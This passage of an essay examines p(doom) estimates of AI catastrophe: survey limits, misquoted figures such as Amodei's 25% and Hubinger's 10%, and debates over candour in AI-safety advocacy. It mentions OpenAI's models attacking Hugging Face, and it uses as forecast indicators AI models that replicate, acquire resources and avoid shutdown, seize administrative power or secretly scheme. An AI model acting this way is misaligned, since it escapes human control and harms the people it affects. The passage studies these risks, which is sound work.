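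Only 15% of the people Grace and colleagues contacted took part. To avoid hearing only from worried people, they described the subject vaguely in the invitation and offered $50. They also checked whether respondents differed from non-respondents and found nothing that would change the results much. These precautions help, but the views of the other 85% remain unknown.

People who attend an event because they are interested in AI risk can give much higher estimates than AI researchers do. Before a talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the audience answered a question nearly identical to the one the researchers were asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the audience's mean answer was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' mean. Part of the gap may come from the wording of the Harvard question, which specified "unimpeded"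 AI development, and from the two years of AI progress between the surveys.

The newest panel figures are lower. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP, a panel of 339 experts whom the organisers chose from industry, academia and policy. Many of them don't build AI. Of the 277 who answered the second set of questions, 60 were economists and 97 worked at policy think tanks (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025).

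In May and June 2026, the median LEAP expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of the world's people within five years. The median forecast for 2050 was 1% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 5% if it is rapid. The survey closed before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July, so the forecasts don't reflect the attack.

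LEAP and the 2023 survey both produced a median of 5%, but for different events. Only LEAP's figure has a deadline. It includes disasters that leave most people alive, while the survey's figure includes futures in which people permanently lose power without anyone dying. LEAP's median expert gave a much higher probability, 62%, when the threshold was lowered to an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050.

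### One opinion counted many times

The median gives some protection against a few liars, but much less against a famous person whom everyone else believes.

Suppose the person at 20% in the ten-person example is a celebrated scientist. The other nine hear the scientist's estimate before they answer, and each gives it one-third of the weight and their own reasoning two-thirds. Anyone who would have said 5% now says 10% (two-thirds of 5% plus one-third of 20%). The mean rises from 6.6% to about 11%, and the median from 5% to 10%. Nobody has lied, and it may be sensible for each person to defer to someone who knows more. But it is a mistake to treat the results as ten separate opinions, because the scientist's view now accounts for 40% of the weight in the mean.

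If the scientist says 50% but believes 20%, the median rises to 20%, whereas it wouldn't have moved if the others had answered independently. Misreporting by one trusted public figure can therefore distort a survey more than misreporting by several ordinary respondents. The influence can also be circular, since a scientist such as Hinton may already have adjusted his public estimate towards the views of colleagues who then defer to it.

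There is some evidence that forecasters rely on public statements. In LEAP's second set of questions, which was about AI in science, forecasters who gave high probabilities often cited public statements by the heads of AI companies. The organisers of the 2022 tournament gave participants a list of seven earlier forecasts and surveys of AI risk, four of which gave a figure of 5%, so the tournament's results aren't wholly independent of those earlier estimates.

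Shendruk objects to aggregates as well as individual guesses, arguing that combining the guesses just produces "a single baseless number". Grace and colleagues concede that their respondents may be poor forecasters, but reply that averages of many noisy predictions can still be fairly accurate. Averaging helps when people err in different directions, because their mistakes partly cancel out. If they all rely on the same interview, averaging won't remove its errors.

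### Lists that mix different outcomes

Websites often collect public figures' estimates in one list, which tempts readers to average them. The *List of p(doom) values* from PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, warns that people use different definitions and often leave out the time span. It labels one entry as the chance of an AI takeover and another as the chance of extinction within 30 years if AI is unregulated. It also lists the median of one survey and the mean of another alongside individuals' estimates.

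A reader who averaged this list would give a survey of many researchers the same weight as a single blogger's opinion. Someone who combined a survey with individuals' public statements could also count people twice. For example, Yoshua Bengio and Dan Hendrycks, who heads the Center for AI Safety, both took part in the 2023 survey and often appear on such lists.

Some entries aren't really estimates. Shendruk's own table gives ">0%" for Sam Altman, which would fit almost any view. PauseAI says LeCun considers doom less likely than an asteroid. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that he considers any estimate a wild guess and thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Converting those two comparisons into percentages could give very different numbers for the same man.

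### Figures that change in retelling

At a conference in September 2025, an interviewer asked Dario Amodei for his p(doom). According to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), he said that he hated the term, then gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" and a 75% chance of them going really, really well. He didn't define "badly" or give a time frame.

A year later, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gave Amodei's estimate as a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades. It linked to Axios's report, which doesn't mention that time span. Axios had explained p(doom) as the chance that AI destroys humanity, which gives the extinction reading some support, but Amodei might also think a permanent dictatorship would be going really, really badly. The institute then contrasted his figure with LEAP's 2% by 2050, which makes the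 two look like competing answers to the same question.

Like some specialists in forecasting, journalists have also made this mistake. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) had already treated Amodei's earlier range of 10 to 25% as the chance that AI destroys humanity. A Windows Central article called the 25% a chance of "AI dooming us all", while its web address connects the same figure with job losses.

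Evan Hubinger's estimate was more precise, but people changed it within days. Shendruk quotes his phrase "within the next decade" correctly, but a few lines later describes the estimate as a greater than 10% chance that AI will destroy us by 2030. The date probably came from Jacob Coxon's phrase "by the end of the decade", which sounds almost the same but describes a period that ends nearly six years earlier.

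Chen (2026), in *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, goes further and attributes Hubinger's probability to Coxon, although the summary beneath the headline separates the two men's statements. Moving the deadline to 2030 makes the claim much more alarming. If the risk were 10% by the end of 2030 and continued at the same yearly rate, it would reach about 22% within ten years.

Hubinger had given the number only as a personal view, but other reports attributed it to a group. Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026) reported that "Anthropic researchers" had put the odds in double digits. In a broadcast transcript published by the television station TPT, the reporter Amrith Ramkumar paraphrased Hubinger as saying "We think". Someone who counted these reports could easily conclude that several researchers had each arrived at 10%.

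Surveys have the same problem. In late 2025, researchers from MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported that experts saw a 20% chance that, within five years, AI would acquire dangerous weapons abilities or do harm on a scale that might kill millions. But the University of Queensland (2026) explains that an outcome could count as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights, so a $150 billion cyberattack that killed nobody would qualify.

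LEAP's 2025 report originally said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030, but the question had asked what share of the panel would describe progress as rapid. A respondent who was certain that progress would be moderate but expected a quarter of the panel to call it rapid would have answered 25%. The organisers corrected the report's wording after critics pointed this out, but they couldn't know how many respondents had misread the question.

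Most of these changes made AI sound more dangerous, though there are only a handful of examples, and the reports that quoted only Hinton's lower range made it sound less dangerous. None of the changes required anyone to misreport a credence. But listing Amodei's 25% as an estimate of extinction distorts the average as much as a false answer would.

### Whether anyone could detect strategic answers

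Nobody can identify a strategic answer just by looking at it. Someone who says 90% may be exaggerating, or may sincerely agree with Yudkowsky.

Researchers can learn a little more from patterns across many answers. In the 2022 tournament, the people most and least concerned about AI agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-run questions but disagreed sharply about extinction. This could happen if some people exaggerated only when nobody could check, or if honest people foresaw similar events over the next few years but disagreed about where they would lead. People who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for biological and nuclear risks, which suggests sincerity, because an advocate trying to raise the alarm about AI would have little reason to inflate those other estimates.

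Forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions doesn't show whether their estimates of AI risk are sincere. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that experts and superforecasters did about equally well overall on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. For example, the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* says experts had given a 21.4% chance to the score that AI achieved on MATH, a mathematics test, while superforecasters had given it 9.3%. These results are some reason to doubt the superforecasters' low estimates of AI risk, but not their sincerity.

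Anonymity removes some motives for lying. MIT Sloan reports that the survey of 272 experts was anonymous and that only combined results were published. An employee who puts the risk at 30% can say so without alarming an employer, and a sceptic can say 0.01% without annoying worried colleagues. But anonymity also protects anyone who wants to push up the published figure, because nobody will ask them to defend their answer.

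Researchers could measure strategic answering in a group even if they couldn't identify who was doing it. They could tell a randomly chosen half of respondents that legislators would receive the results, and tell the other half that the results would only be used to improve future questionnaires. If the first half gave higher answers, some of them were probably trying to influence policy. In the 2023 survey, answers to the main extinction question had a standard deviation of 23 percentage points. With that much variation, researchers would need about 920 people in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference in the means. They would also have to tell both halves the truth about how they intended to use the results.

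### AI forecasters that read the news

Strategic answers may also distort forecasts made by AI systems. These systems have no campaign to fund or colleagues to impress, but they may rely on what people have said in public. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that searches news sources, produces several forecasts of the same event and reconciles them. If such a system searched for the probability of human extinction from AI, it could find Amodei's 25% attributed to the wrong outcome and three versions of Hubinger's estimate that look like separate opinions.

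Using several AI models might not help, since they may all have learned from the same articles. Alur and colleagues also adjust their system's forecasts statistically to counter known biases in language models. Developers can check such adjustments against past elections or interest rates, but they have no past cases of human extinction to check them against.

An AI system could still discount exaggerated claims better than most readers do and trace quotations to their sources more thoroughly. The Forecasting Research Institute now publishes forecasts of catastrophe by AI models, so it matters whether models correct such errors or repeat them. Researchers could test this by giving a model two copies of the same news collection, one quoting Amodei accurately and the other describing his 25% as the chance of extinction. If the model's estimate of extinction risk were higher with the second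 copy, it would have repeated the error.

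## Norms proposed by AI safety advocates and their critics

Surveys and AI forecasters cannot reliably filter out strategic answers, so a lot depends on what speakers choose to say. People who worry about AI have argued among themselves for years about what advocates should say. Few defend stating a false probability. They disagree mainly about how much an advocate may leave unsaid and whether she should give a probability at all.

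### Full disclosure

Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, colleagues at the AI company Conjecture, repeatedly heard people in AI safety say that they wished companies would stop trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches humans at most tasks), but thought a halt was infeasible. These people argued for milder policies instead. They avoided saying anything false, but didn't mention wanting a halt because they thought it would make them sound extreme. In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, Leahy and Alfour (2023) call this lying. On their definition, people lie when they hide a belief in a way that "predictably leads people to believe false things", whatever their intentions.

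Leahy and Alfour's main example was the responsible scaling policy, in which an AI company says which dangerous abilities in its models would make it add protections or pause. They accused safety researchers of promoting these policies while privately believing that all work on AGI should already have stopped, and that continuing it carried a more than 10% chance of killing everyone. When Leahy and Alfour called for a halt, people told them that most of the AI safety community disagreed. Each researcher who kept quiet made the outspoken ones look more extreme, which gave the next researcher another reason to keep quiet. Leahy and Alfour want people to state their true beliefs about "grave matters" even if they expect honesty to make catastrophe more likely. They think lies do more damage than liars foresee, and that people copy their leaders' evasions.

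Several readers also wanted more openness but objected to the word "lying". One suggested "mislead", since most people would call staying silent a lie by omission at worst. The AI safety researcher Daniel Filan pointed out that someone who takes an iron supplement every week without mentioning it also leaves acquaintances with a false belief. Limiting the rule to grave matters would exclude the supplement, but it wouldn't answer Filan's other question of who has a duty to speak. The public may draw conclusions from a famous scientist's silence about extinction but is unlikely to draw any from a junior programmer's.

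Another objection was that people can honestly support a policy they consider second best. Someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour may campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass, as long as she doesn't deny wanting $20. This is a good defence of supporting responsible scaling policies, but it doesn't cover misreporting a probability, because a $15 wage, like Singer's recommended donation, is a proposal.

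Leahy and Alfour may also have misjudged what people believed. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher friendly with many of the groups they criticised, thought good scaling policies could bring the risk below 5% if a regulator required them. Someone who holds that view isn't hiding a belief that only a halt would be enough.

Leahy and Alfour wrote that the "loudest silence" came from Paul Christiano, who had helped develop the idea of responsible scaling policies. Christiano replied that he didn't think he had ever hidden his views, and linked to a post he had written the week before. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, Christiano (2023) called the risk from rapid AI development very large and wrote that a lasting, enforced global pause that included hardware would reduce it more than even very good scaling policies. He backed the policies because he thought they could bring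 most of the benefit, perhaps cutting the risk tenfold, and were more likely to be adopted. He also accepted that people could reasonably refuse to call a company "responsible" if it was causing a 1% risk of extinction.

This comes close to what Leahy and Alfour were asking for, since Christiano states both the policy he would ideally want and the one he promotes. It also suggests that they were wrong to accuse him of hiding his beliefs, although he wrote the post only after several people had asked him to. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, answered similar requests that week in *We're Not Ready* (Karnofsky, 2023). He began by disclosing that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. He wrote that he would pause AI worldwide if it were up to him, but was less sure about a partial pause. Asking people directly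 for their views evidently worked without needing to call anyone a liar.

Evan Hubinger, whose estimate of extinction risk caused a stir in 2026, also responded to the essay. He said he would press a magic button that stopped all progress towards AGI for 50 years, but he didn't think everyone should have to say so. He thought climate scientists had helped their cause by saying that warming was real, and that activists had harmed it by pressing them to endorse shrinking the economy. Joe Collman, another commenter, thought organisations should state both their ideal policy and the one they were currently pushing for. This addresses most of Hubinger's worry, because an organisation can say that a policy would solve the problem if everyone agreed to it without endorsing that policy.

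Leahy and Alfour accused people of "lying for personal gain", a phrase that predictably misleads by their essay's own test. Collman objected that most readers would take it to mean selfishness, when many of the accused wanted influence to prevent a disaster.

Around the same time, a truck circled London's Parliament Square showing Christiano's estimates of a 10 to 20% chance of AI takeover and a 50% chance of doom. The back of the truck carried a slogan attacking responsible scaling. ControlAI, the group behind this campaign for candour, did not at first say who ran the group. Its website later named a director who also worked at Conjecture. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought the quotations were accurate but worried that passers-by would think Christiano agreed with the rest of the campaign. In that case, the campaign would have misled them by selective emphasis.

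### What happened when ControlAI spoke openly

ControlAI gave up short campaigns on subjects like deepfakes and began telling British lawmakers directly about the risk of extinction. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, reports that policy experts had warned the group that politicians would not listen. In little more than a year, it briefed over 150 lawmakers, and 112 supported its campaign. Alfour concludes that persuading people is the easiest step and that most lawmakers had never heard of the danger.

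One critic counted only 35 of the 650 members of the House of Commons among the supporters. The rest sat in the House of Lords or in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish assemblies. The critic also looked up five of the MPs at random and found that only one had spoken publicly about superintelligence. That same month, 33 MPs had signed a motion about the harm chatbots might do to children, so a few dozen signatures on a statement about AI may not be hard to get.

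Two members of Torchbearer Community, one writing as lgonza, gave a more favourable assessment. They disclosed a conflict of interest, since their group works with ControlAI. By 5 May 2026 the campaign had 125 supporters, and about 48.5% of the politicians who met its staff and did not already support it had signed. With roughly three people working on briefings, it had recruited about 94 parliamentarians a year, compared with about 45 for Zero Hour, a climate campaign with a similar structure.

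These figures are good evidence against the claim that politicians can't bear to hear about extinction. They can't show that candour works better than tact, because none of the eight campaigns compared was an AI campaign that avoided mentioning extinction. Politicians who accept a meeting after a cold email are also likely to be more open-minded than those who ignore it. The statement that politicians sign notes that prominent scientists and company heads have called preventing extinction a priority, says that superintelligence would compromise national and global security, and asks for binding regulation. It gives no probability, so a politician could sign it whether they put the risk at 1% or 50%.

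The campaign has since moved beyond collecting signatures. Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, reports that Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP now in the House of Lords, was leading its efforts in Parliament. ControlAI had drafted a ban on developing superintelligence, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel was due to propose in September. According to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026), bills of this kind usually have little chance of becoming law without government support.

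### Plain speaking

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, makes a similar case without calling anyone a liar. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares (2025) asks people to say what they believe "loudly and often", and as though it were sensible rather than shameful. He describes a dinner where he encouraged the guests to speak their minds to an elected official. The boldest concern they raised was that AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that he worried about superintelligence wiping everyone out, perhaps starting within three years.

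One of Soares's examples of a candid statement is "On my model, this is your most likely cause of death." He considers it evasive for someone whose real worry is superintelligence to say that everyone can agree it would be bad if terrorists used AI to make bioweapons. He also objects when someone who thinks the danger is substantial says that even a very small chance of it deserves attention. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% could say this honestly, but it understates the view of someone who puts it at 30%, even though it contains no false number.

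Soares asks speakers to state plainly what they see as the main problem, but not to cause as much alarm as they can. He adds that someone whose estimate of the probability of catastrophe is low only because she expects people to change course should still say that the present course leads to disaster.

Nate Soares's main evidence is the praise that *If Anyone Builds It* received before publication. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement, and one said they had no time. People they reached through distant personal connections, such as the economist Ben Bernanke, also responded well.

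Soares acknowledges that this evidence is selective. Few of the celebrities he and Yudkowsky emailed replied, and most people working in AI and most elected officials declined to comment. The two tried to keep a table of everyone they approached, but it "quickly devolved into chaos", so nobody can calculate an overall success rate. The endorsers had also been offered a whole book of argument, which a minister doesn't get in a ten-minute meeting. Some members of Congress praised the book privately, but none had endorsed it publicly when Soares wrote, which suggests that politicians, at least, still thought candour would harm them.

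Soares and a friend drew opposite lessons from SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety that the governor vetoed in 2024. The friend, who had helped draft it, thought a slightly weaker bill might have passed. Soares thought politicians had mistaken it for ordinary meddling with a new industry, because nobody who expected everyone to die would ask for annual safety reports. He admitted the veto fits both explanations. Buck Shlegeris, head of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replied that a stronger bill would have been easier to attack. Soares said he had expected even at the time that a blunter bill would be less likely to pass but would do more good for the public debate.

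Shlegeris also argued that the dinner shows which beliefs an official will accept, not how people should express them. He thinks advocates should state their concerns plainly but say which ones the listener may not find obvious.

Soares worries that people who can't decide whether the chance of catastrophe is 25% or 90% sound too hesitant to convey what they are sure of, that the race to build superintelligence is reckless. One commenter, who put the chance at about 25%, replied that some ways of stopping would make matters worse, so "this should stop" would not honestly summarize such a view. The commenter compared this demand to that of Iranian leftists who were confident that the Shah's rule should end but hadn't considered what might replace it. Plain speaking can therefore become overstatement if speakers leave out real doubts to sound brave.

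### Testing messages without changing the belief

Advocates can be honest and still care about how their words come across. In a LessWrong discussion of integrity in AI safety, a communicator described working for an organisation that explains AI to policymakers. Its staff run many test sessions with volunteers and rewrite whatever confuses them. But they must convey what they believe, including their uncertainties, and each step of an argument must be valid. The communicator checks arguments against AI by asking whether a similar argument would have been a convincing reason to shut down social media.

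This standard still lets communicators choose what to emphasise. The communicator was happy to discuss confusing experimental results that weaken the organisation's main claims, but wouldn't normally start with them when time was short. That seems fair if a listener who asks gets a full answer, and if the results wouldn't greatly change the listener's view.

A critic in the same discussion thought that most people in AI safety test their messages but drop the honesty requirement. The critic's clearest examples were the collapsed cryptocurrency exchange FTX and a secretive research group called Leverage, and the communicator replied that these were unusually bad cases. Neither person had data on how common such behaviour is. Still, testing and honesty need each other, because staff who keep whichever wording alarms volunteers most may end up with a message that none of the staff believes.

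### Restraint

Some advocates prefer to start with concerns their audience already has. They may talk to a legislator about bioweapons or cyberattacks, and raise the loss of control over AI later or not at all. Seth Herd, another commenter on Leahy and Alfour's essay, pointed out that public speakers get few words, so "obviously we should just not do it" may be a poor use of them. When Trippenbach and colleagues asked Americans what would move them to act, messages about jobs and children did better than messages about extinction.

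Eli Tyre, who had interviewed people working on AI policy, reported a further reason for caution. Officials are busy and judge ideas partly by who brings them. If a clumsy newcomer talks about superintelligence and gets basic facts about Congress wrong, officials may dismiss a similar proposal from an experienced group six months later. Tyre thought the danger was real, and had heard second-hand of someone in Washington who lost standing by admitting to a fear of AI takeover. But Tyre also suspected that the same worry leads policy staff to discourage one another from raising the subject, which keeps it taboo.

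Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* makes a different case for building support first. Written after an attack that it links to warnings of AI doom, the article suggests that such violence may have been foreseeable, because the movement warned the public before it had a broad coalition to turn people's anger into political action. This argument supports giving frightened people something useful and peaceful to do, but it doesn't justify understating the danger.

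Tyre thought that most people who campaign about AI-made bioweapons believe in that threat, so they aren't inventing it. But, as with campaigns about jobs, they mislead by selective emphasis if they let listeners think it is their main reason for campaigning, and listeners may act on that belief. Suppose a legislator thinks a bill is only about bioweapons and agrees to cut everything except a rule on screening DNA orders. If an advocate wanted the bill mainly to prevent an AI takeover, the legislator has cut what she cared about without knowing it.

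ControlAI's old campaign against deepfakes is harder to judge, because its honesty depends partly on how much its organisers cared about deepfakes, which outsiders can't check. Habryka called the campaign misleading, and guessed that the group had exaggerated the harm of deepfakes because it wanted to slow AI down for other reasons. Alfour denied that the campaign was misleading and said that most people find fake pornography of real people abhorrent.

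Tyre thinks a speaker may stay silent about takeover, but that answering a direct question in a way that implies a lower risk than the speaker believes is lying. Habryka tested this rule against a 2023 US Senate hearing, at which a senator asked what risk AGI posed and how likely it was to matter soon. Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, began his answer with "I don't know" and then recommended testing AI systems and monitoring computing power.

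Habryka thought the answer misrepresented Matheny's views. Another commenter thought the question was about timing, so saw no dishonesty. A third thought Matheny avoided the subject without lying, but should have spoken up because two earlier witnesses had played down the apocalyptic risks. None of them could be sure what Matheny believed. Someone who was seriously worried could have said, as Tyre suggested, that the probability is unknown but the concern is credible. That would have been just as cautious and less likely to mislead.

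### No single number

Yudkowsky, whose own estimate appears on many lists of p(doom) figures, has said he finds it unhelpful to ask people for their p(doom) and wishes they would stop asking. In 2008 he advised against making up numerical probabilities without a numerical method, writing that "Numbers should come from numbers." He would rather ask people for the "minimum necessary and sufficient policy" they think would prevent extinction.

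People who agree with him say that quoting a p(doom) starts tribal quarrels, in which each side dismisses anyone whose number is too high or too low. They also object, as *If Anyone Builds It* does, that the number hides what the speaker expects people to do about the danger. One writer leaves numbers out of posts because about half the comments would then be about the number.

But Yudkowsky's question leaves unclear who would carry out the policy and whether "prevent" means reducing the risk to 10%, 1% or zero. Several policies might work together even if none is sufficient alone, and there may be no policy that is both necessary and sufficient. One commenter imagined asking in 1920 for the minimum policy that would stop Germany invading France within 50 years. The commenter thought it would have been better to ask which policies best supported peace and how.

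A researcher who works on preventing AI takeover defended asking for the probability of that specific event. The researcher constantly estimates it under different conditions, such as whether AI systems are secretly scheming and whether the leading company has a three-year lead, because the answers affect which work is worth doing. The researcher thought it would be "crazy" never to give an overall estimate, and disliked p(doom) only because "doom" is so loosely defined. Others recommended giving a range instead of a vague phrase such as "probably not".

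Advocates who named a policy instead of a probability would still be tempted to misstate their views. An advocate who thinks only a worldwide ban would work could say that safety tests would be enough, for the same reason that she might say 5% when she believes 60%.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to any government use of these probabilities. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they consider three ways to justify a probability. Insurers use records of similar accidents, but nothing in the past resembles extinction by AI. Astronomers can combine records of small asteroid impacts with physics to estimate the risk of a large one, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. The third way is personal judgement, which varies widely. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction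 by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too close to zero to see on the graph.

They argue that a forecaster's record on other questions can't settle who is right, because it wouldn't reveal a tendency to overestimate rare events. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, but one of them never gives a forecast below 1%. If the two forecast different sets of events, each would need about a trillion forecasts before the more accurate one was 95% likely to have the better Brier score. That figure is so large partly because using different sets adds a lot of luck to the comparison. If both forecast the same events, about 100,000 forecasts each would be enough. The objection still holds, because no one makes even that many forecasts.

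Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that estimates of AI risk are too high, because people who fear AI are more likely to take up forecasting it and because a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment to the cause in parts of the AI safety community. If so, some people may be overstating their own estimates to impress their peers rather than to influence the public.

Their most important argument is about legitimacy. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation, and "an expert guessed 10%" isn't one. This applies particularly when some people bear most of the burden, as companies that rely on freely available AI models would if governments restricted their release.

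Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, disagreed. Hickman (2024) argues in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities for such events can be useful to policymakers alongside scenarios and verbal predictions, and that they let people track who forecasts AI progress accurately. Such tracking helps more with near-term questions than with extinction itself. One of Narayanan and Kapoor's readers made a stronger reply: if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can confidently call it too small to justify restrictions. A government that does nothing is also taking a risk, and it owes the public an explanation for that too.

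Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism gives speakers a reason to explain their thinking, so that a minister can examine more than the percentage. Like Shendruk's complaint about Hubinger's 10%, it does not imply that a sincere guess is dishonest.

### How the norms compare

None of these proposals permits a speaker to report a credence she doesn't have. They differ much more about when she may stay silent. The table applies some of them to cases their supporters did not discuss.

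| Norm | Overstating | Understating | Not mentioning the danger | Discussing it without a number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure | Lying | Lying | Lying if people will predictably draw a false conclusion | Allowed if the speaker's view is clear |
| Plain speaking | Wrong | Wrong, even if only the phrasing plays the danger down | A mistake if it is the speaker's main worry | Allowed, and often better than quibbling over figures |
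| Tested messages that match beliefs | Wrong | Wrong | Not settled | Allowed |
| Restraint, as Tyre would limit it | Wrong | Wrong | Allowed until someone asks | Allowed |
| Asking about policies instead of p(doom) | Still possible, by demanding more than one thinks necessary | Still possible, by naming a policy one thinks too weak | Not addressed | Recommended |
| No extinction probabilities in policy | Adds to figures that may already be too high | Also gives policymakers an unreliable figure | Not addressed | Recommended |

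Suppose an advocate who thinks the probability of AI catastrophe is 30% is briefing a minister on a bill about cyberattacks. The norm of restraint would allow her to leave out extinction unless he asked. Full disclosure would require her to raise it if he would otherwise assume that cyberattacks were her main worry. She could satisfy both by saying, "This bill would help with cyberattacks. I'm more worried that AI could kill everyone, and the bill doesn't do enough about that." If he asked for a probability, she could say that her guess was about 30% and explain why, or say that she didn't trust any figure enough to offer one, but none of these norms would allow her to tell him 5%.

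## Practices that make a stated probability checkable

An advocate who tells a minister "my guess is about 30%" can give him claims to compare with her other statements, later events and other people's forecasts. He can't directly observe whether she believes the number, but these comparisons make some kinds of misreporting much harder. A careful liar could still pass every check described here.

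### A statement with its parts showing

Suppose an advocate tells an interviewer, "My p(doom) is about 12%." She could publish the same view in this form:

> I think there is a 12% chance that AI will have killed every human by the end of 2050. That is my independent estimate. If I give equal weight to colleagues whose estimates average 2%, I get 7%, which I would use to make decisions. My 12% assumes a 20% chance that governments will be enforcing limits on the most powerful AI by the end of 2030. My estimate is 4% if they are and 14% if they aren't. I also think there is a 20% chance that independent testers will find, by the end of 2030, an AI model that can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. I would raise my 12% to 20% if they did and lower it to 10% if they didn't. My reasoning is on my website, with a dated list of my past estimates. In January 2026 my independent estimate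 was 9%. I raised it in August, after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. I work for a charity whose donors worry about AI, and I own no shares in AI companies.

The full version is too long for the radio, but she can say "about 7% by 2050, after allowing for what my colleagues think" and tell listeners where to find the rest.

How far apart two people seem can depend on the outcome and date they name. In the study reported in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, the worried group put the risk of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. When asked about a wider range of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years, the groups gave median estimates of 40% and 30%.

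The ten-percentage-point gap between the two policy figures doesn't measure how much an agreement would cut the risk, because governments might agree only after a frightening accident, which would itself be evidence of danger. Similarly, a party may win an election because the economy is already bad, so a forecast of the economy "if they win" doesn't show what their winning would do to it (Alexander, 2026, *The AI Forecasting Agenda*). An advocate who wants to state a policy's effect can use a method from *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) and estimate the risk as if the policy took effect immediately, with everything else unchanged.

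A log of revisions lets readers see why an estimate changed. One writer published an all-things-considered probability of doom of 3.38% in 2025 and 17.42% about a year later. Most of the increase came from the writer's decision to defer less to other people, while the writer's independent estimate rose only from 37.5% to 42.2%. Without that explanation, readers might have attributed the increase to alarming developments in AI. Readers can also find a flaw in the published calculation, which averages the 42.2% with superforecasters' 0.88% estimate for a different event, AI killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2050.

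This form of statement would expose a researcher who says 20% on the radio and 1% to a parliamentary committee, since at least one of those figures would contradict her website. It would also make it hard to answer a question about extinction with a figure for AI takeover. If she discloses her employer, listeners can see which way she might be tempted to shade the number, but not whether she wants status or a particular law. The form won't expose her if she invents one set of numbers and repeats it everywhere.

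### Forecasts that come due sooner

Readers can't grade an advocate's forecast of extinction, so they need forecasts of earlier events to grade. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends holding frequent forecasting tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away and recording how well each type of forecaster does.

Questions about smaller harms are useful too. The FBI reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cybercrime in 2025. When the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its expert panel, the median forecast for 2026 was $25 billion if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. The median expert also gave a 50% chance that the US, Britain or the EU would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models.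 The suspension didn't count because the question covered only initial releases, and the company had already released both models. With looser wording, forecasters on both sides could have claimed to be right.

Questions like these would expose someone who exaggerates every danger, but not an advocate who forecasts cybercrime honestly and inflates only the probability of extinction.

Such questions also reveal little about extinction risk unless their answers would change the forecaster's estimate of it. To find questions that would, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for *Conditional Trees*. They asked each for the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100, then for earlier events that would change that estimate and by how much. Most interviews produced a series of increasingly serious warning signs, such as one by 2030, another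 by 2050 and a third by 2070. The researchers turned the answers into 75 precisely worded questions.

Eight skilled forecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how they would change their minds if it did or didn't happen. The researchers used these answers to calculate each question's "value of information", which is how far the answer is expected to move someone's estimate. An event that would be terrifying but almost certainly won't happen has a low value, because the forecaster expects to learn little by waiting to see whether it happens.

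The most informative question was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffective. On average, the forecasters expected its answer to remove 6.3% of their uncertainty about extinction. Another, which scored 3.6%, was whether AI systems would take over administrative power by 2030, for example by freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's people for more than a year. The best of ten popular questions from existing forecasting websites scored 0.28%. Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average about nine times as informative as the popular ones. The sample was tiny, though, and the forecasters made some of their judgments very quickly.

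Rosenberg and colleagues asked their worried and sceptical groups for similar indicators. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find, by 2030, that an AI model could replicate itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The median worried participant gave this a 25% chance and the median sceptic 1%. For a typical pair from opposite groups, learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap in their extinction estimates from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, which would leave about 95% of the disagreement in place.

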